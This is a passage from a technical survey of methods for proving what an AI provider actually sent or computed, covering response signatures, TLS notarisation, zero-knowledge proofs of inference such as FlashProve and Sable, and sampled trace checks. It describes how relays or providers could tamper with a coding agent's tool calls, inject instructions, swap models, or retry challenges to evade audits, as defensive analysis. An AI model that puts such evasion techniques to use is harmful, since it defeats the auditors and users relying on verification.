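An optional part of sign-c closes much of this gap. It encrypts the message body between shim and gateway and leaves only routing information, such as the model name, readable to the relay. The encryption also detects changes, so the relay should not be able to edit the prose unnoticed. It would also protect passwords in the conversation, which a signature does not hide. But a relay that cannot read the body cannot translate formats or count tokens for itself. Encryption with a shared key, as in TLS, also does not prove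 to an auditor who wrote the text.

### Email signatures and other designs

Email has a similar problem because messages pass through servers that can read and change them. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's mail server signs the message body and selected headers, and the sender's domain publishes the public key in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. Luo and colleagues took the idea of signing selected parts at the origin from DKIM. A recipient can't determine from DKIM alone whether a missing signature is suspicious, so a companion standard, DMARC, lets a domain publish a policy on missing signatures.

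*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) adapts both to AI responses. The provider signs the text together with the model's name, its own name and the time, and publishes whether it signs every response. If it says it does, clients must treat an unsigned response as unattributed.

This draft standard would not help the coding agent much. Its signature covers the assistant's text but not the tool calls or the request. Because the request is unsigned and the recommended limit on a signature's age is an hour, a relay could return a recent "approve" in answer to a different question. The client must also check that the address it contacted is on the provider's list, so an agent using an independent relay would reject every response unless the provider had authorised that relay. The auditor could have trouble too, because marking a key as retired invalidates every signature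 ever made with it. Flores reserves that step for stolen keys.

The HTTP Message Signatures standard by Backman and colleagues is more general. It lets a server choose which parts of a message to sign, such as the status code, certain headers and a digest of the body. Proxies can then change the unsigned parts without invalidating the signature, but a digest of the raw body no longer matches if a relay rewrites the JSON. The standard is already used outside AI. DFlow's *Request signing* describes an API that signs responses on request and includes an identifier chosen by the client to guard against replay.

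Liu and colleagues propose a signed envelope containing the model's name, which sign-c omits, as well as the tool name and arguments, the finish reason and a client nonce. The listed fields do not include a hash of the request, so a relay could keep the nonce, add a hidden instruction and return the provider's correctly signed answer to the altered request.

AEX covers the most, signing the whole response, including prose and token counts, together with a hash of the request. It allows for legitimate changes by letting a relay sign a receipt stating that it turned one version of a response into another. The client decides whose receipts to accept. A receipt identifies who made the change but does not show that the change was harmless.

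Guan also handles streaming. The provider numbers the pieces of the response *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, hashes each piece with its number to get *H*ᵢ, and links the hashes:

chain₀ = *H*(request commitments)

chainᵢ = *H*(chainᵢ₋₁, *H*ᵢ)

It signs the last value in the chain. Suppose the model answers "approve" in one piece and "after fixing the login check" in the next. If the relay drops the second piece, the chain ends at a different value and the final signature does not match. Signed checkpoints can confirm the part received so far, but an agent should wait for the final signature before running anything. On a single machine with a simulated provider, checking took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a complete response and 0.8 milliseconds for a streamed one.

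| Design | Signed part of the response | Link to the request | Harmless rewriting of the JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | Tool calls, finish reason | Request hash, session, turn | Signature survives reordering and spacing |
| Liu and colleagues' envelope | Model name, tool call, finish reason | Nonce | Should survive, but untested |
| AEX | Everything | Request hash, optional nonce | Survives reordering and spacing; other changes need a receipt |
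| Flores's draft | Text, model name, time | None | Survives if the text is unchanged |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Parts the server chooses | Optional | Breaks a digest of the raw body |

### What providers sign today

No large provider appears to offer a signature that clients can use to check ordinary responses. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found no such signature in the major providers' tool-calling interfaces or in the specification of MCP, a common protocol between agents and tool servers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised in October 2026, still describes signed responses as a feature providers have yet to ship.

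The large providers already use signatures for other purposes. OpenAI signs the web requests that its browsing agent makes and publishes the key, according to Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. OpenAI also signs webhooks, the automatic notifications it sends to customers' servers. Wilson explains that it signs these with a secret the customer also holds, so the signature can't prove to an auditor that OpenAI sent the notification.

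Anthropic signs a model's extended reasoning blocks but not its text or tool calls, according to Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key*. Anthropic's servers check these signatures when a client sends the blocks back. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records an incident in January in which the servers rejected some signatures as invalid, and the company advised customers not to mix traffic between its own service and those of Amazon and Google. In November 2026, Anthropic presented FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced a response, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models*.

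Signing takes too little computing time for that to be what holds providers back. In *Sign Your Outputs*, meawoppl (2026) argues that every major lab could start immediately, since all of them already authenticate each request. Incentives may matter more. Flores notes that a provider that signs a false claim about its model gives the customer lasting evidence, whereas it could deny an unsigned one. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues for introducing protections in stages that each immediately benefit those who adopt them.

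Some smaller services do sign their responses. Phala signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the response. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* states that every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. The signature shows only that Eigen Labs named that model, although the document presents it as proof that the model is authentic.

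Another weakness of EigenAI's format is that it joins the four parts without separators. Suppose a user asks "Is this advice sound? Delete the backups." and the model answers "No." Someone could later present the prompt as "Is this advice sound?" and the output as "Delete the backups. No." If they kept the spacing the same, the joined text would be identical and the signature would still verify. The original user would notice the change, but an auditor might not. Flores's draft prevents this by signing the length of the output, and Phala's by signing two separate hashes.

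### Evidence from a TLS session

A client can also obtain evidence of what a provider sent when the provider signs nothing. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, and DECO, a research design, prevent the client from having the complete TLS session keys until it can no longer change the record. In an ordinary TLS session, the client has the complete keys and could forge the saved record.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes the version with a notary, an outside party that takes part in the connection without seeing its contents:

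1. The client and the notary open a TLS connection to the provider together. Each holds a share of the session keys, and neither can complete the session alone. To the provider it looks like an ordinary connection.
2. They jointly encrypt the client's request, using a calculation that does not reveal the request to the notary.
3. The response arrives, and only the client learns what it says.
4. The notary signs a short commitment to the record of the session.
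5. The client later reveals selected parts to an auditor, such as the install command but not a password. The auditor checks them against the notary's signature and the provider's TLS public key.

In DECO, the party that wants the evidence takes the notary's place, and the client can prove facts about the record in zero knowledge. An auditor who arrives a month later was not part of the session, so the notary version fits the example better. But the auditor then has to trust the notary, because the notary and the client together hold all the keys and could collude to invent a session.

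The joint encryption requires the client and notary to exchange a lot of data. A standard method turns the calculation into a circuit of simple logic gates and sends about 32 bytes for each AND gate. Encrypting one 16-byte block with AES-128, a cipher widely used in TLS, takes about 5,100 such gates. That is roughly 160 KB per block, or 10 MB for each kilobyte of request. A coding agent that sends 100 KB of code and conversation would exchange about 1 GB with the notary for a single turn. Other methods can reduce this traffic. Responses can also require less, because once the client has committed to the encrypted response, the notary can hand over its key share and let the client decrypt alone.

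When a relay sits between the agent and the provider, notarising the agent's own TLS connection would prove only what the relay sent. To prove what the provider sent, the relay would have to open its connection to the provider jointly with a notary and pass on the evidence. *TrustedARI* (2026) instead proposes that the agent and the routing service hold shares of the TLS secrets for the connection to the provider. The agent then acts as the second party, and the routing service cannot forge the provider's messages on its own.

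## Proving the whole computation of a response

A signature or a notarised TLS record can show what the provider sent, but not which model generated it. A proof of computation can link the response to the provider's published weight commitment.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that works on a model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and describes it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve and similar systems build on older mathematics for checking a very large calculation by asking a few random questions about it.

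### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Running a language model consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a grid of numbers and multiplies it by a grid of weights. Suppose *A* holds the numbers that enter a layer, *B* holds the weights, and the provider claims that *C* is the product *AB*:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
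```

The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but there is a cheaper check. It picks a random vector *r*, here (1, 2), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*:

- *Br* = (5×1 + 6×2, 7×1 + 8×2) = (17, 23)
- *A*(*Br*) = (1×17 + 2×23, 3×17 + 4×23) = (63, 143)
- *Cr* = (19×1 + 22×2, 43×1 + 50×2) = (63, 143)

The results agree. If the provider changes the 50 in *C* to 51, *Cr* becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. For large matrices, checking the product takes much less computation than calculating it. Multiplying two 5,120 × 5,120 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications of single numbers, while the check takes about 79 million.

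The check works only if the provider cannot predict *r*. A provider that knew *r* would be (1, 2) could change the bottom row of *C* from (43, 50) to (45, 49), because 45 + 2×49 is also 143. The verifier must therefore choose *r* after the provider has committed to *C*.

Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. If the verifier picks each entry of *r* at random from the *p* possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system of the same name that uses the prime 2,130,706,433, so a wrong product would pass at most about once in two billion checks.

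Checking remainders could also let a wrong result pass, because two numbers that differ by *p* count as equal. Sable's design prevents this by keeping every sum in a matrix product between −2²⁹ and 2²⁹ (about 537 million), so a product that is right modulo *p* is also right in ordinary arithmetic.

### The sumcheck protocol

The check above still requires the verifier to read every entry of the matrices, including the secret weights. Sumcheck, a protocol from 1992, reduces a claim about a matrix product to a claim about one number from *A* and one from *B*.

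It treats a pair of numbers as two points on a straight line, at positions 0 and 1, so the pair also has values at other positions. The line through *u* and *v* has the value *u* + *t*(*v* − *u*) at position *t*. For example, the line through 1 and 3 has the value 5 at position 2. With the same matrices, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random row position, 2, and a random column position, 3. Extending the rows of *C* to position 2 gives (67, 78), and extending that pair to position 3 gives 100.
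2. Extending the rows of *A* to position 2 gives (5, 6), and extending the columns of *B* to position 3 gives (8, 10). If *C* = *AB*, then 5×8 + 6×10 must equal 100, and it does.
3. The prover has to prove this sum without sending the two pairs. It turns them into the lines 5 + *X* and 8 + 2*X*, and sends their product, *g*(*X*) = 40 + 18*X* + 2*X*². The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
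4. The verifier picks another random position, 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144. It now needs only one number from *A*, which is 5 + 4 = 9, and one from *B*, which is 8 + 2×4 = 16. Their product is 144, so the check succeeds.

Suppose the provider again changes the 50 to 51. The value in step 1 becomes 106, so the prover needs a polynomial with *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 106. It might send 43 + 18*X* + 2*X*², which equals 147 at position 4 instead of 144. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two positions, so checking a random position almost always reveals that the polynomial is false.

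In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models Solberg tested, the pairs in step 2 would be lists of 5,120 numbers. Each round of sumcheck halves the lists, so 13 rounds reduce each list to a single number. A claim about the number the verifier needs from *A* is a claim about the previous layer's output, and another sumcheck reduces it to a claim about that layer's input. This repeats layer by layer from the response back to the request, which the verifier already has. The only claims left to check are about single numbers derived from the weights, such as the 16.

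### Committing to the weights

The verifier cannot calculate the 16 because it does not have *B*. The provider therefore needs a commitment that lets it prove one derived number at a time. An ordinary hash of the weight file would not allow this, since the provider could open it only by revealing the whole file.

Sable builds a weight commitment with a Reed–Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code. The provider treats a list of *n* weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at 2*n* points. For example, the list (5, 1) stands for 5 + *X*, which has the values 5, 6, 7 and 8 at the points 0 to 3. Changing the list to (5, 2) gives 5, 7, 9 and 11, so three of the four values differ. In general, changing any weight alters more than half of the values. The provider puts the 2*n* values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root as its commitment.

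To prove the 16, the prover repeatedly halves the encoded list using the random positions from sumcheck, commits to each shorter list, and ends with one number. The verifier opens random places in the lists and checks that the prover halved them correctly. A false list differs from the true one in so many places that the checks will almost certainly find a difference. Sable opens 153 places in every column of weights.

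These openings gradually reveal the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would let a client reconstruct all the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve uses a hiding commitment instead, but one commitment supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

A weight commitment identifies a set of weights but does not connect them to a product name. A provider could commit to a small model and advertise it as a large one, and every proof would still verify. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from them. For a closed model, someone else has to make the connection, such as an evaluator that tests the model under the published commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants gave a lot of attention to this use, in which auditors would check whether the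 running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version.

### Lookup tables for the non-linear steps

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications directly, but a model also rounds numbers and applies nonlinear functions, such as the exponential used to turn scores into probabilities. Proof systems replace these steps with fixed tables of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

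Take a small table that halves a number and rounds up: 0→0, 1→1, 2→1, 3→2. Writing each pair as input + 10 × output turns the table into the numbers 0, 11, 12 and 23. Suppose the model applies the function to 3, 1 and 3 again. The prover has then used the entries 23, 11 and 23, and it commits to the counts: 23 twice and 11 once. The verifier picks a random number *Z* and checks the equation

Σ 1/(*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σ *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*)

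where *a*ᵢ are the entries the prover used, *v* runs over the table, and *m*(*v*) is the count for each table entry. With *Z* = 31, the left side is 1/8 + 1/20 + 1/8 = 0.3 and the right side is 2/8 + 1/20 = 0.3.

If the prover falsely claims once that 3 gives 1, it uses the number 13, which is not in the table. The left side becomes 1/8 + 1/20 + 1/18, or about 0.231. Changing the counts would not make the two sides equal, except at a few values of *Z*, because no table entry contributes a multiple of 1/(*Z* − 13).

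In arithmetic modulo *p*, a false entry that appears exactly *p* times adds *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is zero, so the equation can still hold. A 16,384-token sequence in Sable needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times *p*, so a prover could repeat a false entry that many times. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups of about a billion, too few for any entry to appear *p* times, and giving each group its own counts.

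The tables also need a commitment. A server that could choose its own table for the exponential could change the model's answers without altering the weights. Solberg therefore requires a registry to publish one digest for the weights and another for every other constant. The client must never take either digest from the server.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

The verifier in these examples asks its questions live, which doesn't help an auditor who arrives later. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for a live exchange by letting the prover derive the questions itself. The prover hashes the commitment, the request, the response and all its messages so far, and uses the result as the next random question. Anyone can later repeat the hashing to confirm that the prover answered the right questions.

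In the matrix example, the provider needed to know *r* before it could swap in the row (45, 49). Now *r* comes from a hash of the committed matrix, so changing the row also changes *r*. The provider can still try many false matrices until one produces an *r* that lets it pass the check. If each try had a one in two billion chance of success, a fast computer could find such a matrix quickly. Sable therefore draws its sumcheck questions from about 2¹²⁴ possible values.

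Solberg puts Sable's overall chance of error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, after accounting for a computational puzzle that slows each attempt. A prover that evaluated the hash 2⁶⁰ times would have at most about one chance in nine trillion of getting a false statement accepted.

### FlashProve

FlashProve also uses lookup tables, Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees, and adds zero knowledge. Anthropic tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. Each of the model's expert layers contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks one of them for each token. Another expert runs for every token. Only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are therefore used for any one token.

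In the offline phase, the provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. For each request, it then records the execution trace (the intermediate values between input and output) and proves that every step follows from the committed weights. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report on the technical paper, explains that the prover records only the experts that ran. The prover also proves that the router chose correctly, without revealing the choice. The model's design stays public.

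A machine with one 80 GB H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of RAM can generate the proof. The prover loads the weights onto the GPU a few layers at a time.

| Step | Result for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once |
| Client's initial download | About 6.5 MB |
| Prove one request alone | About 58 seconds |
| Prove a batch of 24 requests | About 223 seconds |
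| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |

Batching raises throughput from about 17 to 110 tokens per second because all the requests in a batch share the queries to the weight commitment. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 123 tokens per second for batches of 64, but FlashProve's guide describes that size as unreliable on 80 GB cards.

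The 110 tokens per second include the prompts. Each of the 24 requests occupies a window of 1,024 tokens, and 24 × 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds comes to 110 per second. The window is a hard limit in the current version. It is enough for a short question and answer, but a coding agent's request can easily be many times longer.

Even so, FlashProve performs much better than VerInf, an earlier open-source system that also handled Llama 4 Maverick. 孙 reports that VerInf, running on a much smaller computer, took 14.3 hours to prove a pass over 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6 GB proof that took 17.7 hours to check. The difference in hardware makes the proving times hard to compare, but it cannot explain why VerInf's proof is about 5,000 times larger than FlashProve's.

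### The output tokens one proof covers

In Anthropic's main test, each proof covered only the first output token. According to 孙, the proof confirmed that the committed model gave this token the highest score. Solberg describes the same default. For the coding agent, such a proof might cover only the opening of a tool call. It would not cover a package name that came later, such as the misspelled `reqeusts`.

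FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply. A model's score for a token depends only on the text before it, so the prover can run the model over the prompt and the complete reply together and examine the score at every position. 孙 reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to proving time, because the prover has to process the whole window anyway. FlashProve checked 39.1 reply tokens per second.

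Solberg notes, however, that this option only requires each reply token to meet a looser criterion than being the model's top choice. More than one token can therefore pass at the same position, which gives a dishonest provider some freedom to alter the reply.

FlashProve does not check random sampling either, so a provider could pick its own "random" numbers to steer the model towards a less likely answer. It also does not check that the reply is complete. If the model wrote "approve after fixing the login check" and the provider cut the reply after "approve", the shorter reply would still verify.

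### What the Lean proofs establish

A mistake in a proof system can cause it to accept false statements without anyone noticing. Anthropic's team reduced this risk by proving the completeness, soundness and zero knowledge of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

FlashProve comes with two verifiers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). One is a slow reference version written in Lean, with Lean proofs that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a faster C++ version for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always agree.

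Anthropic acknowledges that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and does not guarantee that they match. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand and compare them with the paper and the code. The release includes an interactive visualiser to help with this.

A bug in the C++ verifier could make it accept a false proof, though an auditor with a single disputed response could run the Lean version instead. The prover is not formally verified. Its bugs cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but they could make honest proofs fail or leak the weights. Lean also cannot check whether a theorem covers what a user wants to know. For example, an auditor could not use a soundness theorem about one output token to verify the rest of the command.

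Sable has no machine-checked proofs, and tests can catch only the forgeries that somebody thinks of trying. Solberg tested it by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and by building targeted forgeries, and the verifier rejected them all. But one forgery, which changed every token that a small test model generated, would have passed if a single bound in the verifier had been slightly looser.

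Some researchers are trying to close the gap between proof and code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes translating working cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and using AI systems to write the correctness proofs, which Lean then checks. FlashProve's fast verifier is in C++, so it would need different translation tools. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, describes a Lean formalisation of VEIL, the company's method for adding zero knowledge to proofs built on hash functions.

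### Sable and DeepProve

Sable proves a stronger statement than FlashProve but provides no privacy. One proof covers every token of a reply, as well as the random sampling and the stopping rule. The random numbers used for sampling come from a seed that includes a nonce from the client, so the server can't choose them. The server could still refuse requests until it gets a nonce it prefers, but clients can detect this by counting refusals.

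The verifier also has to see the entire input, including any system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds before the user's message), which many providers keep secret. Anyone who checks a batch of Sable proofs also learns information about every request in it, so a provider should not batch different customers' requests together.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) proves all generated tokens in zero knowledge, using sumcheck and lookup tables. It checks the finished text instead of proving the generation process step by step. The tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Google's Gemma 3.

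| | FlashProve | Sable | DeepProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 |
| Zero knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output tokens covered | One by default, all as an option | All | All |
| Tokens proved per second | 110 in batches of 24 | 44 for one 4,096-token sequence | 2.9 for GPT-2, 1.4 for Gemma 3 |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

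The speeds were measured on different models and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long per active weight and token as Sable does on its dense models, which use all their weights for every token. FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which, like Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepProve can reach about 31 tokens per second by spreading the work over several machines.

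Sable's proofs are much larger than FlashProve's, at 106 to 477 MiB, but Sable handles longer texts. It proved a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and a 16,384-token sequence in 398 seconds, both on one GPU. An auditor could easily download a few proofs of this size, but attaching one to every chat message would be impractical.

These systems have improved quickly on zkLLM (2024), which produced proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes. Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per weight and token. Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM as covering only particular parts of the calculation.

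### The surrogate model

All the equations above require exact whole numbers. Commercial services run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step and can give slightly different results depending on the hardware and the order of operations. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove statements about an integer version of the model, which does not always produce the same words as the original.

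In figures Solberg cites from FlashProve, the surrogate's top choice differed from that of the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Suppose an honest provider generates a 50-token reply with the original model, always choosing the top token. If disagreements were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, the surrogate's top choices would match the entire reply only about 3% of the time. Code and commands are often more predictable than ordinary prose, so the real rate may be higher, but a strict check of every token would still reject many honest replies. A looser check rejects fewer of them but is easier for a dishonest provider to pass.

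Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, also points out that failed proofs can leak secrets. Whether the surrogate agrees with the original depends on the hidden weights and intermediate values. A customer could send many requests, note which ones the provider failed to prove, and learn something about the model, even if every successful proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. Song proposes checking samples of the floating-point calculation instead.

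Solberg proposes serving the surrogate to customers, so that the proof concerns the model that wrote the response. For a single request, the paper's engine for doing this generated 27.5 tokens per second with Qwen2.5-32B, slightly more than the 25.3 of an ordinary 8-bit version. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

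Customers would also get a slightly worse model. The surrogate of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. On the two Qwen3 models, the surrogates scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points below the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. An ordinary 8-bit version lost at most 0.5 points. A provider competing on quality might not accept the surrogates' lower quality, but the loss may be small enough for a special auditable service.

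A valid proof shows that the committed model gives this response, but not that the provider ran that model when it answered. If a smaller model happens to write the same text, the provider can still produce a valid proof afterwards. The client loses nothing in that case, because it receives the same response the committed model would have given.

### Proofs made afterwards

The obvious objection to proving every response is the computing time it takes. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which ran an 8-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as long as processing them with vLLM. At vLLM's highest tested load, the ratio was about 94. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as its own engine takes to compute the same tokens.

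The FlashProve ratios compare proving with prefill, the stage in which a model reads a whole text in one pass. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio to the total GPU time for serving a long reply would be lower. Proving a batch of 24 requests takes about nine GPU-seconds per request, which costs a little under one cent if an H100 costs $3 an hour. Solberg puts a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A bank might pay that for a decision worth thousands of dollars, but probably not for every chat message.

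The provider can prove only some of its responses, and can do so after sending them. FlashProve's design returns the response immediately and leaves the proof to separate hardware, which repeats the calculation from stored records. Proving one in every thousand requests would add about 7% to the provider's prefill computation, whereas proving every request would multiply it by 72.

Random selection can still catch a provider that often cheats. If the provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests and an auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one substituted response is about 95%. The provider must sign its responses before it learns which requests the auditor chose. Otherwise, it could run the right model on those requests and replace the original answers.

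A missing proof is useful evidence only if honest providers can nearly always produce one. If differences between the surrogate and the served model cause 10% of honest proofs to fail, an auditor who picks 60 responses should expect about six failures even from an honest provider. The auditor can reduce the computation needed for proofs by picking fewer responses, but the differences between the models then make each failure harder to interpret.

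Proving later also delays protection. 孙 points out that a user may receive a malicious response before the check finishes, and that a proof cannot recover secrets that have already leaked. A coding agent that waited for a FlashProve proof would pause for at least a minute before every command. Anthropic calls its results "intermediate progress", a phrase Constantin (2026) also highlights in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

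Delay matters much less to the auditor in the running example, who needs a proof of one response from a month ago. The provider would need to have kept the exact request and settings. The request's length is the bigger obstacle. If the agent sent 100 KB of code and conversation, the request contained roughly 25,000 tokens, about 25 times FlashProve's limit and more than the 16,384 in Sable's longest test.

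## Proving a random sample of the computation

A provider can prove a few steps that it could not predict, instead of every step of a response. It commits to the execution trace before it learns which parts the verifier will check, then opens or proves those parts. A provider that ran a much smaller model would have errors almost everywhere in its trace, so even a small sample would probably include one.

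### Committing before the challenge

Think of the trace as a chain of blocks, each of which takes in some numbers and passes its results on. A block might be one matrix product for one token, or a whole layer. A sampled check has three steps:

1. The provider runs the model and records the numbers that pass between blocks. It puts them in a Merkle tree and sends the root along with the response.
2. The verifier picks some blocks at random. This choice is the challenge.
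3. For each chosen block, the provider shows that the committed output follows from the committed input and the committed weights.

Neighbouring blocks share an entry in the tree, because the output of one is the input of the next. The provider therefore can't show one value when the verifier checks block 7 and a different one when it checks block 8.

The method fails if the verifier reveals its challenge before the provider commits to the trace. Suppose a trace has 1,000 blocks and the verifier names the 20 it will check. The provider can invent an input for each of the 20, compute those outputs correctly, fill the rest of the tree with arbitrary values, and pass every check after doing 2% of the work.

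A dishonest provider could also answer with a cheaper model and run the real one only when somebody asks about its internal values. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) prevents this by making the provider commit to a summary of those values before the question arrives. A tool called a sparse autoencoder produces the summary, which is a short list of active features. In one comparison, the method detected all 11 attackers that an earlier scheme without this commitment had missed. Committing added at most 2.1% overhead when the server handled 32 requests at once.

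### Retrying until the sample is favourable

Making the provider commit before the sample is chosen does not prevent cheating if the provider can start again. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenge is a hash of the provider's own commitment. If the sample includes a block that would expose cheating, the provider can change the commitment, hash again and get a different sample.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured how quickly a provider could evade random checks by retrying. They divided a GPT-2 computation into 27 chunks, 25 of which were candidates for checking, and falsified one value between two chunks, which made both chunks wrong. A random sample of ten had a 65% chance of including at least one of them. A provider that could retry until the sample missed both needed three attempts on average, and 16 in the longest of 200 trials. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds,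 so the longest trial took a fifth of a second.

One remedy is to take the challenge from somewhere the provider doesn't control. The auditor can send a fresh random number after receiving the commitment, or both sides can agree in advance to use a particular future value from a public source of randomness. Lim and Yong point out that the provider must also register only one commitment per request. Otherwise, it could register a thousand, wait for the challenge and present the one that passes. Refusing to answer the challenge must also count against the provider.

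For the coding agent, the provider could sign the root of the trace together with the response. A month later, the auditor would choose the blocks with its own random numbers, and the provider would have to open them against the one root it had signed.

The other remedy is to take so many samples that retrying doesn't help.

### The probability of detection

Suppose a fraction *f* of the blocks are wrong and the verifier draws *k* blocks at random, independently of one another. Each draw misses the wrong blocks with probability 1 − *f*. All *k* draws miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one is

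*P*(detection) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 315 draws and 1% of blocks wrong, the chance of drawing at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.99³¹⁵, or about 96%. If only one block in 10,000 is wrong, it is 1 − 0.9999³¹⁵, or about 3%. Reaching 95% at that rate would take about 30,000 draws.

| Share of blocks that are wrong | Detected with 105 draws | Detected with 315 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.998% | Over 99.999% |
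| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% |

The formula does not include the size of the model. A provider that saves money by serving a smaller model, or by storing the weights at lower precision, has to cheat throughout the calculation, so a few hundred draws will detect it whether there are a million blocks or a billion. But a provider changing one package name in one command needs only a few wrong blocks, which are harder to find by sampling when the calculation is larger.

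### Why FlashProve-Next uses 315 samples

Song's FlashProve-Next, released in November 2026, is the most detailed design of this kind. It uses the Fiat–Shamir transform and takes enough samples to allow for retries.

Song sets a threshold of one half and asks how likely a provider is to get a response accepted if at least half of the computation is wrong. Each draw then misses with probability at most 1/2, and 105 draws all miss with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service, about 18 billion billion. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

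2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in two trillion. The target for the whole system is 2⁻⁴⁰. With 104 draws, sampling alone would use up the entire allowance and leave nothing for the other ways in which a proof could go wrong.

The 315 draws come from three pools, with 105 draws from each. One pool covers the computation for reading the input, another covers generating the reply, and the third covers the choice of each token. With a single pool, a provider could hide its cheating in the reply. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation is only about 5% of the computation, so a provider that used a cheaper model for the entire reply would stay far below the threshold.

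With separate pools, an error confined to one pool can also be caught by only 105 of the 315 draws. If 1% of the blocks in that pool are wrong, the chance of detection is 65%. The 96% in the example above applies only if the errors are spread evenly over all three pools.

Within each pool of computation, FlashProve-Next draws blocks in proportion to their cost, so *f* is a share of the computing work. A stricter threshold needs more draws:

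| Threshold | Draws per pool | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 |

Song estimates that the work of proving grows roughly in line with the number of draws, so a 10% threshold would take 6.6 times as much work as the default. In another mode, the client or auditor supplies a random seed after receiving the commitment, which makes retrying harder. Song reduces the total to 153 draws in this mode, with an error probability of at most 2⁻²⁰ over 2³⁰ attempts.

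### Checking floating-point arithmetic

FlashProve-Next avoids the surrogate-model problem by checking the floating-point calculation that the server ran. Before serving any requests, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights in the form it uses, the number formats, any hidden prompts, and the rule and secret key for choosing tokens. While the serving software runs as usual, added code records the values entering and leaving each block. After the response is complete, a separate program commits to this record and proves the sampled blocks in zero knowledge. The verifier needs the published commitment, the request, the response and the proof, but not the weights.

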